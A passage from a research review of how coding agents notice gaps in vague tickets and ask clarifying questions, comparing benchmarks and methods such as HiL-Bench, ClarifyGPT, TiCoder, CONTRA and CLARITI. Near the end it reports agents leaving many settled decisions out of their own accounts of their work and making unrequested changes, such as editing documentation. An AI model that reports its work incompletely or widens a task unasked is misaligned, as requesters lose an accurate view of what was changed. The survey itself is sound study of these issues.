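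Qwen may have succeeded because it knew the published standards or because it remembered the actual repair. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that some models do well in the Hidden condition partly because of data leakage, the presence of test material in a model's training data. OpenAI later found that frontier models could reproduce parts of SWE-bench solutions, which makes leakage more plausible but does not show what happened on this ticket. Testing Qwen on tickets written after its training would separate the two explanations. If knowledge of standards was enough, Qwen used population-level information, namely that people who ask for a date parser usually want one that follows the standard.

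### Giving one agent the job of noticing gaps

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested newer models on a version of SWE-bench Verified with underspecified tickets. They divided the work between an "intent agent", which monitors the history of the run for missing information, and a "main agent", which explores the repository and edits the code. Their single-agent baseline has the same opportunity to ask, because the coding agent is prompted at every turn to check whether the ticket is underspecified and to question the user if it is. *Curiosity by Design* had already divided the work similarly for a simpler coding assistant, with one model to classify requests as clear or unclear and another to write the questions.

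With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two-agent system resolved 69.4% of tickets and the single agent resolved 61.2%. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article citing figures from the revised paper, reports that Sonnet 4.5 resolved 54.8% when it could not ask questions and 70.4% when it had the full ticket. A machine-written summary of *Ask or Assume?* instead attributes the 70.4% to an agent that had to question the user before starting work. Either way, the two-agent system came within one percentage point of an agent that had all the information or knew from the start that some was missing.

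Both systems used the same language model and could question the user, so the gain of 8.2 points came from how Edwards and Schuster organised the work. An agent focused on finishing a repair may be slow to notice that its plan rests on an assumption. The timing of the questions fits this explanation, since the single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the run, while the two-agent system asked 85% of its questions in the early and middle stages. Late questions are less useful if the agent has already built on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* that one early wrong assumption in a long task can lead to errors that the agent can't reverse.

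The two-agent system asked no questions on 156 of the 500 tickets (31.2%). It resolved 76.9% of these, one ticket fewer than Sonnet resolved with no chance to ask (77.6%). On the other 344, the two-agent system resolved 66%, while the totals imply that Sonnet without questions resolved only about 44%. The system therefore asked mostly where asking helped, even though every ticket had information missing. For the tickets it resolved among the 156, Sonnet must have found what it needed in the code, guessed it or remembered it.

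A model that selects tickets poorly can also compensate by asking more questions. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, reached the same 69.4% in the two-agent system but asked about 87% of tickets, with an average of 8.7 questions on each. Sonnet averaged 3.1 on the tickets it asked about. Over the whole benchmark, Kimi asked more than three times as many questions for the same result. The resolve rate does not reflect this difference because extra questions don't annoy a simulated user. However, *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that Ask or Assume often fails to ask necessary questions.

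### Gaps that the code cannot fill

An agent repairing an established library has thousands of lines of code as evidence of how the software should behave. Without that evidence, it does much worse. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three ambiguous versions of each of 750 self-contained programming exercises. One version omits the goal, another omits technical constraints such as the sort order, and the third replaces a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". Three senior engineers checked that solving each version required making assumptions.

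GPT-4o passed 89% of the clear exercises on its first attempt and 9% of the ambiguous ones. The researchers corrected mismatched function names before scoring, so naming errors alone do not explain the failures. Exercises with vague terms had the lowest pass rate, at 7%, compared with 10% for both missing goals and missing constraints. Sonnet 4.5's 54.8% on underspecified tickets is far higher, though the comparison is loose because Sonnet is a newer model and may have memorised some SWE-bench repairs. GPT-5.6 Luna's 6% on the Upwork jobs described earlier, when it could not ask questions, also suggests that existing code helps, since those clients mostly wanted new software and there was little existing behaviour to copy.

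Agents that could hold a conversation recovered much of what was missing, though the amount varied widely. In ClarEval, a fixed script plays the user. If the agent asks about order, for example, the script replies that the list should be in descending order. Of eleven agents, GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing constraints and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93%, while Aider, a coding tool running on GPT-5, recovered 40%. Every agent had instructions that encouraged clarification, so these figures measure how well agents ask once prompted, not how often they would ask in ordinary use.

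Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made a harder test, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by removing ways to succeed without help. Trained annotators inserted three to five "blockers" into each of 150 software tasks and 150 database questions. A blocker is a missing value, an ambiguous instruction or a contradiction that stops the agent from completing the task correctly. Reviewers rejected any blocker that an agent could resolve by searching or by a lucky guess. They also checked that reference models passed no more than 5% of tasks without help.

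The agent can ask questions through a tool named `ask_human`. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the missing information if the question targets one, or "irrelevant question" if it doesn't. *Recall* is the share of blockers the agent resolves by asking, and *precision* is the share of its questions that are relevant. The Ask-F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low. An agent that asks fifty questions to resolve four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, and scores 14.5%.

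The table gives pass rates when at least one of three attempts succeeds, with every answer supplied in advance and with `ask_human` instead.

| Model | Database: answers supplied | Database: must ask | Database: recall | Software: answers supplied | Software: must ask | Software: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
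| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The pass rates understate how well the agents notice gaps, because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with an independent 60% chance of resolving each blocker would resolve all four in a typical task only 13% of the time. Recall, the share of blockers resolved, is a better measure, but it was below 40% for every model on the software tasks. The GPT models seldom asked for help and started building on their assumptions instead. Opus 4.6 asked more often, but only 26% of its questions on software tasks were relevant.

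These results are consistent with the 69.4% in *Ask or Assume?*, where an agent could often succeed without finding every gap because the code contained the rest of the missing information. HiL-Bench includes only gaps that the code can't fill, so it better tests whether an agent knows when to ask. But its pass rates don't show how often an agent would fail on ordinary tickets, because many of those have gaps that an agent can fill by searching.

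Trinh and colleagues also tested how the agent notices gaps. When Opus 4.6 had the database questions and `ask_human` but no access to the database or its documentation, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. For example, one question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races. The phrase sounds clear, but the agent can search the database and its notes and find that nobody has defined how short a quick stop is. Recall fell least for contradictions, which are often visible in the text of the task. For most gaps, then, an agent has to investigate the software before it can see what the requester left out.

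The researchers also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for high Ask-F1 scores. The trained model asked better questions and passed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between database and software work. The researchers conclude that the model learned to recognise uncertainty it could not resolve by itself. If so, part of the skill is general, like a programmer's knowledge of when to stop searching, and does not depend on a description of the person who sent the request.

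### Tests that require unstated behaviour

When an agent fails a vague ticket, the tests may be at fault. SWE-bench takes its main tests from the developers' own fix, so the tests may check details that the developers happened to choose, as in the `copy` case. In 2024, OpenAI identified overly specific tests as a weakness of the original benchmark and created the Verified subset partly to remove them.

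It did not remove them all, as the 2026 audit by OpenAI described earlier showed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* explains that the flawed tests require particular implementation details or check functions that the task does not describe. It also wrongly applies the audit's figure of 59.4% to the whole benchmark. The audit implies at least 82 flawed tasks, or about 16% of the 500. The true number could be higher, because OpenAI audited only tasks that models often failed.

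A hidden test is a poor substitute for the requester when it checks a detail the requester doesn't care about. Suppose the requester wants a new option and doesn't mind what it is called, but the test checks for one specific name. An agent that picks another name would satisfy the requester but fail the test. Asking wouldn't help, since the requester has no preference, and neither a model of the requester nor a close reading of the code would reliably produce the name.

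If a test in Ambig-SWE rejects every solution except one that the agent could not have known about, the agent fails in the Full, Hidden and Interaction conditions alike, and the gaps between them shrink. But the simulated user had the developers' discussion of the ticket, which sometimes contains the detail that the test checks. An agent could therefore do better in Interaction by learning something that the original reporter never knew. That gain would show the value of access to the developers, not of understanding the person who wrote the ticket.

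*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the source of Trinh and colleagues' software tasks, avoids the problem by giving the agent a list of requirements and the names and formats its code must use. This makes the scoring fairer but removes the ambiguity, so the benchmark doesn't measure how an agent handles a vague request. HiL-Bench puts gaps back in, and its reviewers check that each gap has a single, unambiguous resolution that the simulated human can supply.

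### Which steps depend on the requester

Finding a file or reproducing a crash requires only facts about the code. Noticing a gap is less simple, because every ticket leaves many details unspecified, such as variable names and the order of functions in a file. An agent that asked about all of them would be useless, so it needs a way to pick out the gaps that matter. *Asking What Matters* uses rewards to train a model to do this.

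An agent can find some gaps from logic and the code alone. Without knowing anything about people, it can tell that two instructions contradict each other or that a parser needs a fallback value nobody has supplied. But a query for "quick pit stops" will run with any cutoff. To notice that the request is missing something, the agent has to realise that the requester probably has a particular cutoff in mind and would reject a count based on another. In HiL-Bench, human annotators made these judgements when they chose the blockers, and the model learned them through the training rewards.

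*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the judgement explicit. In one of its prompts, an agent that does household tasks in a text-based game must rate from 0 to 1 how much the goal leaves open. For each open detail, the agent must consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option or more likely has an unstated preference. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask for clarification. The prompt contains no facts about any individual user, so the agent has to rely on what it has learned about users in general. That supports the weak claim for gaps of this kind, although a designer could supply some of the same information as a fixed list of things to ask about.

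An agent that follows a project's conventions also makes a small assumption about the requester. The code contains the conventions, but it can't show whether this requester wants them followed. For a bug fix in a mature library, assuming so is safe enough that an agent could treat it as a rule. It is less safe for a ticket like `copy`, where the requester may be objecting to the convention.

None of these steps used a model of a particular person, yet Sonnet 4.5 with a separate intent agent came within a point of the best comparison score. This is evidence against the claim that an agent needs a model of the individual requester, at least for tickets about existing software where the requester knows the answers and gives them willingly. Real requesters are often busy and don't always know the answer, so an agent that can't find a detail in the code also has to choose its questions carefully.

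## Finding questions by comparing how candidate programs behave

An agent can look for good questions by writing several programs that fit a request and running them on the same inputs. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one program keeps one copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4], while another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns [1, 3, 4]. Both programs fit the wording of the request, so the agent can ask which result the requester expects and use the answer to choose between them. The agent can find this question without a profile of the requester, so such methods are the strongest practical case against the view that it must model the requester.

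### Asking where programs disagree

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a procedure. A language model writes a few difficult test inputs, and a simple script makes many more by changing them slightly, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The model then writes several solutions, and ClarifyGPT runs them all on these inputs. If the solutions always produce the same outputs, it treats the request as clear and returns one solution. Otherwise, it groups the solutions by their outputs, takes one from each group, and has the model write questions about the differences.

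One request for a function to sort a list did not specify the sort order. ClarifyGPT asked only whether the order should be ascending or descending. GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that questions the user about every request, asked five questions. One was about the preferred programming language, although the request included a Python function header.

ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 short Python exercises as ambiguous. Ten people answered its questions, and the share of exercises that GPT-4 solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. These people based their answers on the unit tests, which list expected outputs, and had no wishes of their own about the programs, so some of the gain may come from details of the tests reaching the model. That can't be the whole explanation, because when a language model answered each system's questions from the same tests, ClarifyGPT reached 78.7% and GPT-Engineer 73.8%.

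*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, which shows the requester a test and asks whether it is right. A language model writes candidate programs and tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program and picks the test that divides the programs most evenly, scoring each test by the smaller group divided by the larger. A test that 50 programs pass and 50 fail scores 1, and either answer eliminates half of them. A test that splits them 90 to 10 scores 0.11, and one of the answers would eliminate only ten. With even splits, six answers reduce 64 programs to one.

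*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 15 programmers had to find the one correct program among five. They succeeded 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time when they first accepted or rejected two tests. Part of the improvement came from having fewer programs to read, because correct answers to the tests left only three or four. When the programmers had to supply the expected outputs themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than 40%.

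One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw a test with the answer 0 for the list [1, 2, 4, 6] accepted it. When the test left the answer blank, half the programmers filled in 3. TiCoder eliminates every program that contradicts an answer, so a mistake like this eliminates the correct program.

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a larger test in which the answers came from a reference solution instead of the requester, so they were always correct. GPT-4-32k solved 67.1% of the Python exercises without any questions, 81.6% after one question and 83.7% after five. For 12.6% of the exercises, none of its 100 candidate programs was correct, so no question could have helped.

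TiCoder comes close to a counterexample to the weak claim, because it narrows down the candidate programs by asking the user rather than by knowing what people usually mean. Whether it is a full counterexample depends on where those candidate programs come from.

### When agreement hides a misreading

Both methods detect ambiguity from differences between programs that a model wrote. Programs can also differ because one has a bug, and a question about that difference wastes the requester's time. The programs can also agree because the model misreads the request the same way every time.

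*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which all 20 programs written by the model DeepSeek-V3 misread a request in the same way. The request was to delete "repeating" connections from a graph, and it included an example in which every copy of a repeated connection was removed. The programs kept the first copy and deleted the rest. Because the programs agreed, ClarifyGPT would not have asked a question.

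Their own system, SpecFix, rewrites the request instead of asking about it. It groups the sampled programs by behaviour and checks each group against the examples in the request. If every program fails, SpecFix repairs one until it passes. The language model then looks for the smallest change in wording that would lead to the repaired program instead of the faulty one. Here it added "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input", and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote correct programs. In tests with three models on two sets of exercises, SpecFix changed 24% of the requests and raised the overall share of correct programs by 4.3 percentage points.

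SpecFix could repair the graph request because the requester had supplied the missing information as an example. If a request has no examples, SpecFix can only make the model's most likely reading more likely. Ana and Ben, who sent identical tickets about the `copy` setting but wanted different programs, would still get the same program.

### How CONTRA checks a question

*CONTRA* describes a method that starts from questions instead of programs. Suppose a shop owner asks for a function that lists products from cheapest to most expensive but doesn't say how to order products with the same price. Python's built-in sort leaves equal items in their original order, so 20 sampled programs may all do that, and comparing them would not reveal that she wants ties listed alphabetically. The method generates the question about ties first, then has the model write programs for different answers to it.

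It collects questions in rounds. In each round, the language model proposes some questions given those already collected, and others from the request alone. It then merges duplicates. The search stops after two rounds with no new questions, or at a set limit. For each question, the model writes two plausible answers that fit the request and differ only on the point in question. For a question about ties, the answers could be "keep the original order" and "sort them by name".

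The language model then makes two checks by reading. A question is *relevant* if it concerns behaviour that the program must have and the two answers specify different versions of that behaviour. A question about the shop owner's favourite editor would fail this check. A question is *resolved* if the request already answers it. To mark a question as resolved, the model must cite words in the request that support one answer and rule out the other. CONTRA keeps questions that are relevant and unresolved.

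Next it runs programs. The model writes three programs for answer A, three for answer B, and at least seven inputs that are valid under both. CONTRA runs all six programs on every input. An output is *stable* if at least two of the three programs for an answer produce it. Let o_A(x) and o_B(x) be the stable outputs on input x, and leave either undefined if its three programs all disagree. With X as the set of shared inputs, the check is:

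Diff(q) = 1 if, for some x in X, o_A(x) and o_B(x) are both defined and o_A(x) ≠ o_B(x). Otherwise Diff(q) = 0.

Suppose one input is a pen for $2, a cup for $2 and a bag for $1, in that order.

| Answer given to the model | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Stable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the original order | bag, pen, cup | bag, pen, cup | pen, cup, bag | bag, pen, cup |
| B: sort ties by name | bag, cup, pen | bag, cup, pen | bag, cup, pen | bag, cup, pen |

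The third program for answer A mistakenly sorts from most to least expensive, but its output is discarded because the other two agree. The stable outputs differ, so Diff(q) = 1 and the question is kept. ClarifyGPT might have treated the faulty program as a sign of ambiguity and asked about the sort direction, which the owner had already given.

CONTRA's check can discard a good question if no input contains two products at the same price, because the outputs then match. It can also keep a useless question if two of the three programs for one answer share a mistake that is absent from the programs for the other answer. A mistake that the model makes regardless of the answer is less harmful, because it appears in both groups of programs.

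Finally, the language model chooses which of the surviving questions to ask. After each answer, it rereads the conversation and either picks another question or stops. It asks at most five questions. If the owner mentions that no two products ever cost the same, the model can drop the question about ties.

Checking every question takes a lot of computation, since each one requires six programs and at least 42 runs. A faster version checks only the questions the model is about to ask, which reduced the number of checks by 66% to 96%. The quality of the questions changed little for three of the four models but fell sharply for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

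### Results on ClarifyCodeBench

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test that CONTRA uses. Two PhD students took 419 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems from online platforms, and deleted one to three details from each. For each deletion, they wrote a "key question" whose answer is the deleted text, producing 690 in total. When an agent asks a question, GPT-4o judges whether it matches a key question. If it does, the agent receives the stored answer. Otherwise, the agent is told that nothing is ambiguous on that point.

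Without a special method, the models that Fang and colleagues tested asked few useful questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.29 questions per problem, and 0.24 with extended reasoning. On problems with two deletions, the best model asked both key questions 8% of the time. Questions about ties and other comparison rules were among the hardest to find, and none of the five models tested without extended reasoning asked more than 12.5% of them.

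*CONTRA* used newer models and added 80 complete problems on which an agent should ask nothing. Precision, recall and F1 are calculated as in HiL-Bench, with key questions in place of blockers. The table gives averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Direct prompting tells the model to ask a question or write the program, and Ask or Assume adds its intent agent.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
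|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 41.61% | 19.28% | 25.30% |
| Ask or Assume | 33.02% | 23.60% | 27.32% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.59% | 28.29% | 20.37% |
| CONTRA | 45.42% | 38.01% | 41.20% |

CONTRA had the highest F1 with every model. It still missed 62% of the key questions. ClarifyGPT had low precision, as one would expect if many disagreements between programs come from bugs.

CONTRA's better questions barely improved the finished programs. With GPT-5.5, it asked 37% of the key questions and direct prompting asked 15%, but the share of correct programs rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. ClarifyGPT reached 64.0%, a difference of two or three problems, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 may have guessed many of the deleted details correctly, or it may have failed many problems for other reasons. A run with every answer supplied would help separate these explanations. Better questions seem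 to help an agent little on problems like these.

A separate comparison ran CONTRA and two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenHands, on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. CONTRA scored an F1 of 19.86%, against 9.63% for Claude Code and 10.61% for OpenHands. CONTRA and Claude Code each asked questions on 5% of the complete problems, and OpenHands on 32.5%. CONTRA's F1 was less than half its average with the other four models, so the procedure evidently depends a great deal on the language model's existing knowledge.

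The researchers also removed one step at a time, using GPT-5-mini.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 36.20% | 34.56% | 35.36% |
| Without running programs | 28.04% | 38.88% | 32.58% |
| Without the relevance check | 31.27% | 33.91% | 32.54% |
| Without the resolution check | 26.46% | 32.40% | 29.13% |
| Without adaptive selection | 20.96% | 36.72% | 26.69% |

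In CONTRA, running the programs added 2.8 points of F1, about as much as the relevance check. The resolution check added 6.2 points and adaptive selection added 8.7. In those other steps, a language model reads text and judges what is worth asking. Running the programs seems to be the part of CONTRA that depends least on people, but it accounts for a small part of the gain.

### How much of this is knowledge about people

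CONTRA has no record of who sent a request and does not estimate what that person knows. It would ask Ana and Ben the same question and rely on their answers. That is evidence against the individual claim, at least for short programs and requesters willing to answer. The procedure also does not require a hypothesis about what the requester believes, which counts against the mental-state claim, although the language model could be forming such hypotheses internally.

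The weak claim is easier to defend, because CONTRA depends on "plausible" answers. If five products cost the same, there are 120 ways to order them, and every one fits the shop owner's request. The language model proposes the original order and the alphabetical one, not an order by the third letter of the name. It can pick out plausible orders because it learned from text and code that people wrote for their own purposes. What it learned is population-level information, though CONTRA never presents it as a fact about people.

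A designer could replace the language model with a program that enumerates every function consistent with the request, starting with the shortest. Many candidates would be programs nobody wants, but the requester could reject them, so the system would ask extra questions rather than produce the wrong software. Twenty perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million programs, but even a short function has far more variants than that, and few shop owners would answer twenty questions about a sorted list. A system with no information about what people want might therefore find the right program eventually, but it would fail the standard of asking no more questions than the requester will tolerate.

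*Curiosity by Design* relies more explicitly on learned expectations. It trains a small language model on 9,969 synthetic pairs of vague requests and clarifying questions, and the model writes questions without running any programs. CONTRA has the advantage of being able to test whether an answer would change a program. But it still needs a source of questions to test, and *Curiosity by Design* suggests that learned expectations can supply many of them.

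F1 also depends on the two students who decided which questions counted as key, so it measures agreement with them as well as the usefulness of the questions. In one problem from Fang and colleagues, a stack holds 100 cards and the program must process at most 100 instructions, each of which adds or removes one card. The students deleted a sentence guaranteeing that the stack is never empty when a card has to be removed. But the guarantee still follows from the remaining numbers, because at most 99 cards can be gone before any instruction. An agent that worked this out would have no reason to ask, and the benchmark would count a miss. Conversely, a sensible question that the students did not anticipate lowers precision.

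### Wishes that leave the output unchanged

Comparing programs' outputs can't reveal a preference that doesn't affect those outputs. Jia and colleagues explicitly set aside performance, resource use and coding style. Suppose Dana, the developer who refuses new dependencies, asks for a function that reads dates. One program imports a new package, another uses only the standard library, and both return the same dates on every input. CONTRA would discard the question of which program she prefers. It would do the same if one program cost more to host than her client could afford, or was too convoluted for her team to maintain.

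Comparing returned values would probably also miss the ambiguity in the `copy` ticket. Ana's program would honour the setting and Ben's would warn that it will be removed, but both would probably return the same table of word weights. A comparison would have to monitor warnings and memory use as well to tell them apart.

A designer can extend the comparison in this way for some wishes, since software can measure running time, count new dependencies and estimate a hosting bill. But someone has to choose what to measure, and a sensible choice reflects what developers usually care about. Maintainability is harder to measure because it depends partly on who will maintain the code. The comparison can also pick up differences that hardly anyone minds, such as the exact wording of an error message.

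Candidate programs are harder to compare in larger software. ClarifyGPT does not suit programs that take images or files as input, and Mu and colleagues expect trouble with programs that return no output. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that requesters may be unable to judge tests of complex code. Lahiri, who helped develop TiCoder, notes that the results so far concern self-contained functions, while real software changes stored data, runs several processes at once and depends on other systems. Generating many candidates also takes a lot of computation when each one spans several functions.

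*CONTRA* includes a first attempt at handling repositories, a Claude Code plugin that lists unsettled decisions after the agent has changed the code. The researchers tried it on 40 past changes to single functions in six Python projects. The plugin reported 262 decisions, 116 of which the agent had left out of its own account of its work. This suggests that agents settle many points without reporting them. It does not show that the developers would have cared, because a language model assessed the reports and no developer used them.

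One demonstration concerned Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, and a request to "Add Brotli decoding support", Brotli being a compression format. The plugin listed five decisions:

- The agent had created a public name that other programmers might come to rely on.
- It had edited the documentation without being asked.
- It had written no test for the new behaviour.
- It had left the project's minimum version of another library too low for Brotli to work.
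- It had announced support for every format that the other library could decode, not only Brotli.

Only the last came with a test on which the agent's program and an alternative behaved differently. The version problem could also change behaviour, but only on a machine with the older library installed. For the public name, the documentation and the missing test, the plugin had to rely on the language model to predict what a developer would want to know.

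## Choosing questions the requester can answer

An agent learns nothing from asking a question the requester can't answer, even if the answer would matter a great deal to the code. Suppose a user reports that an online shop sometimes shows yesterday's prices. The fault may lie in the cache, a store of recent results that the program reuses to save time. The agent could find the fault quickly if it knew what the cache held when the page loaded. The user can't tell it, because he saw only a page with the wrong prices, but he can quote an error message or send a screenshot.

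In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) illustrate this problem with a question about a cache manager. They measured which missing information hurts a coding agent most and which questions an issue reporter can answer. They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions that are both useful and answerable.

### Which gaps hurt the agent most

The researchers began with notes by the experts who had screened SWE-bench issues for OpenAI. They took 112 issues that the experts had rated at least 2 for underspecification, on a scale from 0 to 3, and sorted the missing information into six categories. They needed no new categories when they checked 50 more issues.

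Next, GPT-5 rewrote each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues three times, hiding a different selection of categories each time. An agent running on Seed OSS 36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, attempted 700 of the rewritten issues without being able to ask questions. It solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the full issues. Ambig-SWE, an earlier study led by the same researcher, found a similar loss from shortened issues. Because the researchers now knew which categories each rewrite lacked, they could also estimate how much each category mattered.

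They did this with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a statistical model predicts that an agent will solve 20% of tickets that have neither an error message nor steps to reproduce the problem, 40% with the message alone, 30% with the steps alone, and 44% with both. The message adds 20 points if it is added first and 14 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 17. The steps add 10 or 4, so their value is 7. The two values add up to the full gain of 24 points. With six categories, the average covers every order in which they could be added.

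| Category | Example of what is missing | Issues that lack it | Share of total Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | The stack trace | 65% | 34.0% |
| Implementation details | Which functions to change | 37% | 18.4% |
| Version or environment | The Python version | 3% | 16.3% |
| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the bug | 12% | 14.3% |
| Expected behaviour | The correct return value | 33% | 10.5% |
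| External references | Documentation behind a dead link | 15% | 6.5% |

The ranking is uncertain because the categories' confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers treat the order as a trend, not a statistically significant result. They also averaged absolute values, so a large share shows that a category changes the prediction but not that it helps. Their statistical models predicted success with over 80% accuracy, which they compare with 52% for always predicting the more common outcome. But if the agent failed on 76.3% of the rewritten issues, always predicting failure would be 76.3% accurate, so the models may have learned less than the comparison suggests.

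The paper is also inconsistent about how often two of the categories are missing. The percentages above come from its table, where 65% of issues lack error information and 33% lack the expected behaviour, but its text reverses the two figures. Of the appendix's five annotated examples, four lack the expected behaviour and three lack error information, but five examples are too few to show which version is correct.

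The researchers conclude that the information reporters most often leave out is not what agents most need, but how well the data support this depends on whether the text or the table is right. If the text is right, reporters most often omit the expected behaviour, which ranks fifth in usefulness to agents. If the table is right, they most often omit error information, which is also the most useful, and the main support for the conclusion is that version details are rarely missing but rank third.

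These tickets, like the developer surveys, are mostly about faults, so the ranking may be quite different for requests for new features. Expected behaviour is the category most likely to include what the requester wants, but its low rank in these tickets may not mean that agents seldom need to know this.

### What issue reporters know

To find out which questions reporters can answer, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 shortened issues. GPT-5 then checked whether the shortened issue or the original answered each question. A question was *answerable* if only the original answered it, *unanswerable* if neither did, and *redundant* if the shortened issue already did.

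An automated comparison found 60 differences in how the answerable and unanswerable questions were written, and the researchers grouped these into four pieces of advice.

| Advice | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence the user can share | "Share the stack trace" | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
| Ask for exact values | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
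| Ask for the smallest useful piece | "Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this" | "Describe your entire architecture" |
| Ask for something the user can do or see | "Run pytest -v and share output" | "What would happen if you refactored?" |

The differences between the two groups are all small. The main text describes all 60 as statistically significant, but the appendix does not mark nine of them that way. The advice is still plausible and resembles what developers wanted from bug reports in a survey by Bettenburg and colleagues.

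The researchers contrast their approach with modelling each user's expertise, but their advice works only because of what issue reporters usually know. A reporter sees screens, error messages and the output of commands, but seldom the order in which a program runs its middleware (the code that handles a request on its way through). The engineer who wrote the middleware could easily answer a question about that order, but an agent that filtered its questions for ordinary reporters would never ask her. The filter is therefore a model of the requester, based on role rather than on anything about the individual. With a profile of the engineer, the agent could make an exception for her.

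A designer could replace the learned filter with a fixed form that asks for the version, the error message and the steps to reproduce, but the form would still depend on the designer's knowledge of reporters. An agent could also ask every question and accept "I don't know", but then the requester would have to read many useless questions.

A coding agent can also look for facts in the code and ask people only what they want. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) uses a similar rule for factual questions. One of its prompts tells a language model to ask for clarification only if the user can resolve the problem by stating what they mean, without knowing the answer to their own question. If the question is clear but the model can't answer it, the model should abstain. This rule assumes only that people in general know what they mean.

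Requesters sometimes can't answer a clarifying question. The person who filed the `copy` ticket didn't know whether the setting should work. People may also lack the knowledge they need to explain what they mean. In an example from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), a user would have to specify that they mean the state that ruled a place in the 14th century to get the answer "the Holy Roman Empire", and they may not know enough to do that.

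When a requester can't answer a question, the agent can sometimes ask a different one that they can answer. A shop owner can't choose between two database indexes, but she can say whether her staff look up orders by customer name or by date, and the agent can use her answer to choose the index. The agent has to know what shop owners are likely to understand in order to see that the second question is better.

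### Training a model to ask fewer questions

CLARITI, a version of the open-weight model Qwen3 8B, writes questions about a ticket before a separate agent starts to code. The researchers first trained it to imitate 3,000 examples, which another language model had prepared by removing information from real tickets and writing questions about what was missing. After this stage, CLARITI often asked about things the ticket already stated, or asked questions that would fit almost any ticket.

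They then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 more issues. For each issue, CLARITI wrote eight sets of questions, a larger model scored them, and training made the sets with above-average scores more likely. The most direct reward would have been whether the coding agent's repair passed the tests, but that would have required a full coding run for every set. The researchers used four cheaper scores instead:

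- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer.
- **Diversity:** the share of questions that don't resemble others in the set or in recent sets.
- **Answerability:** the share of questions that the original issue answers.
- **Relevance:** the average weight of the questions' categories, with error information weighted most heavily.

The reward is the average of the four scores. A set of questions that scores below 0.5 on non-redundancy or diversity gets zero on every score after that one. Without the redundancy check, CLARITI could have raised its answerability score by asking for information already in the ticket, since the original issue also answers those questions.

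The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 shortened issues. GPT-5 played the requester and took its answers from the original issue.

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| CLARITI after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
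| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| None, but with the original issue | 41.6% | 0 | – |

The agent solved about as many issues with CLARITI's questions as with GPT-5's (three more), but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. The answerable share of their questions was almost the same, so CLARITI did not ask fewer because it was much better at choosing questions reporters could answer. The two differed more in what they asked about, with 26% of CLARITI's questions about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

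One ticket described unwanted spaces in PDF files made by Sphinx, a documentation program. CLARITI asked for screenshots, a short example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked for an intermediate file and asked whether the spaces in it were explicit or "glue", the stretchable spacing that the typesetting program TeX inserts. On a ticket about the plotting library Matplotlib, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano asked only unanswerable or redundant questions, while CLARITI asked nothing. The researchers think this is probably a by-product of the penalties for bad questions. They also found that GPT-5 was better at identifying gaps that require a deep understanding of the code.

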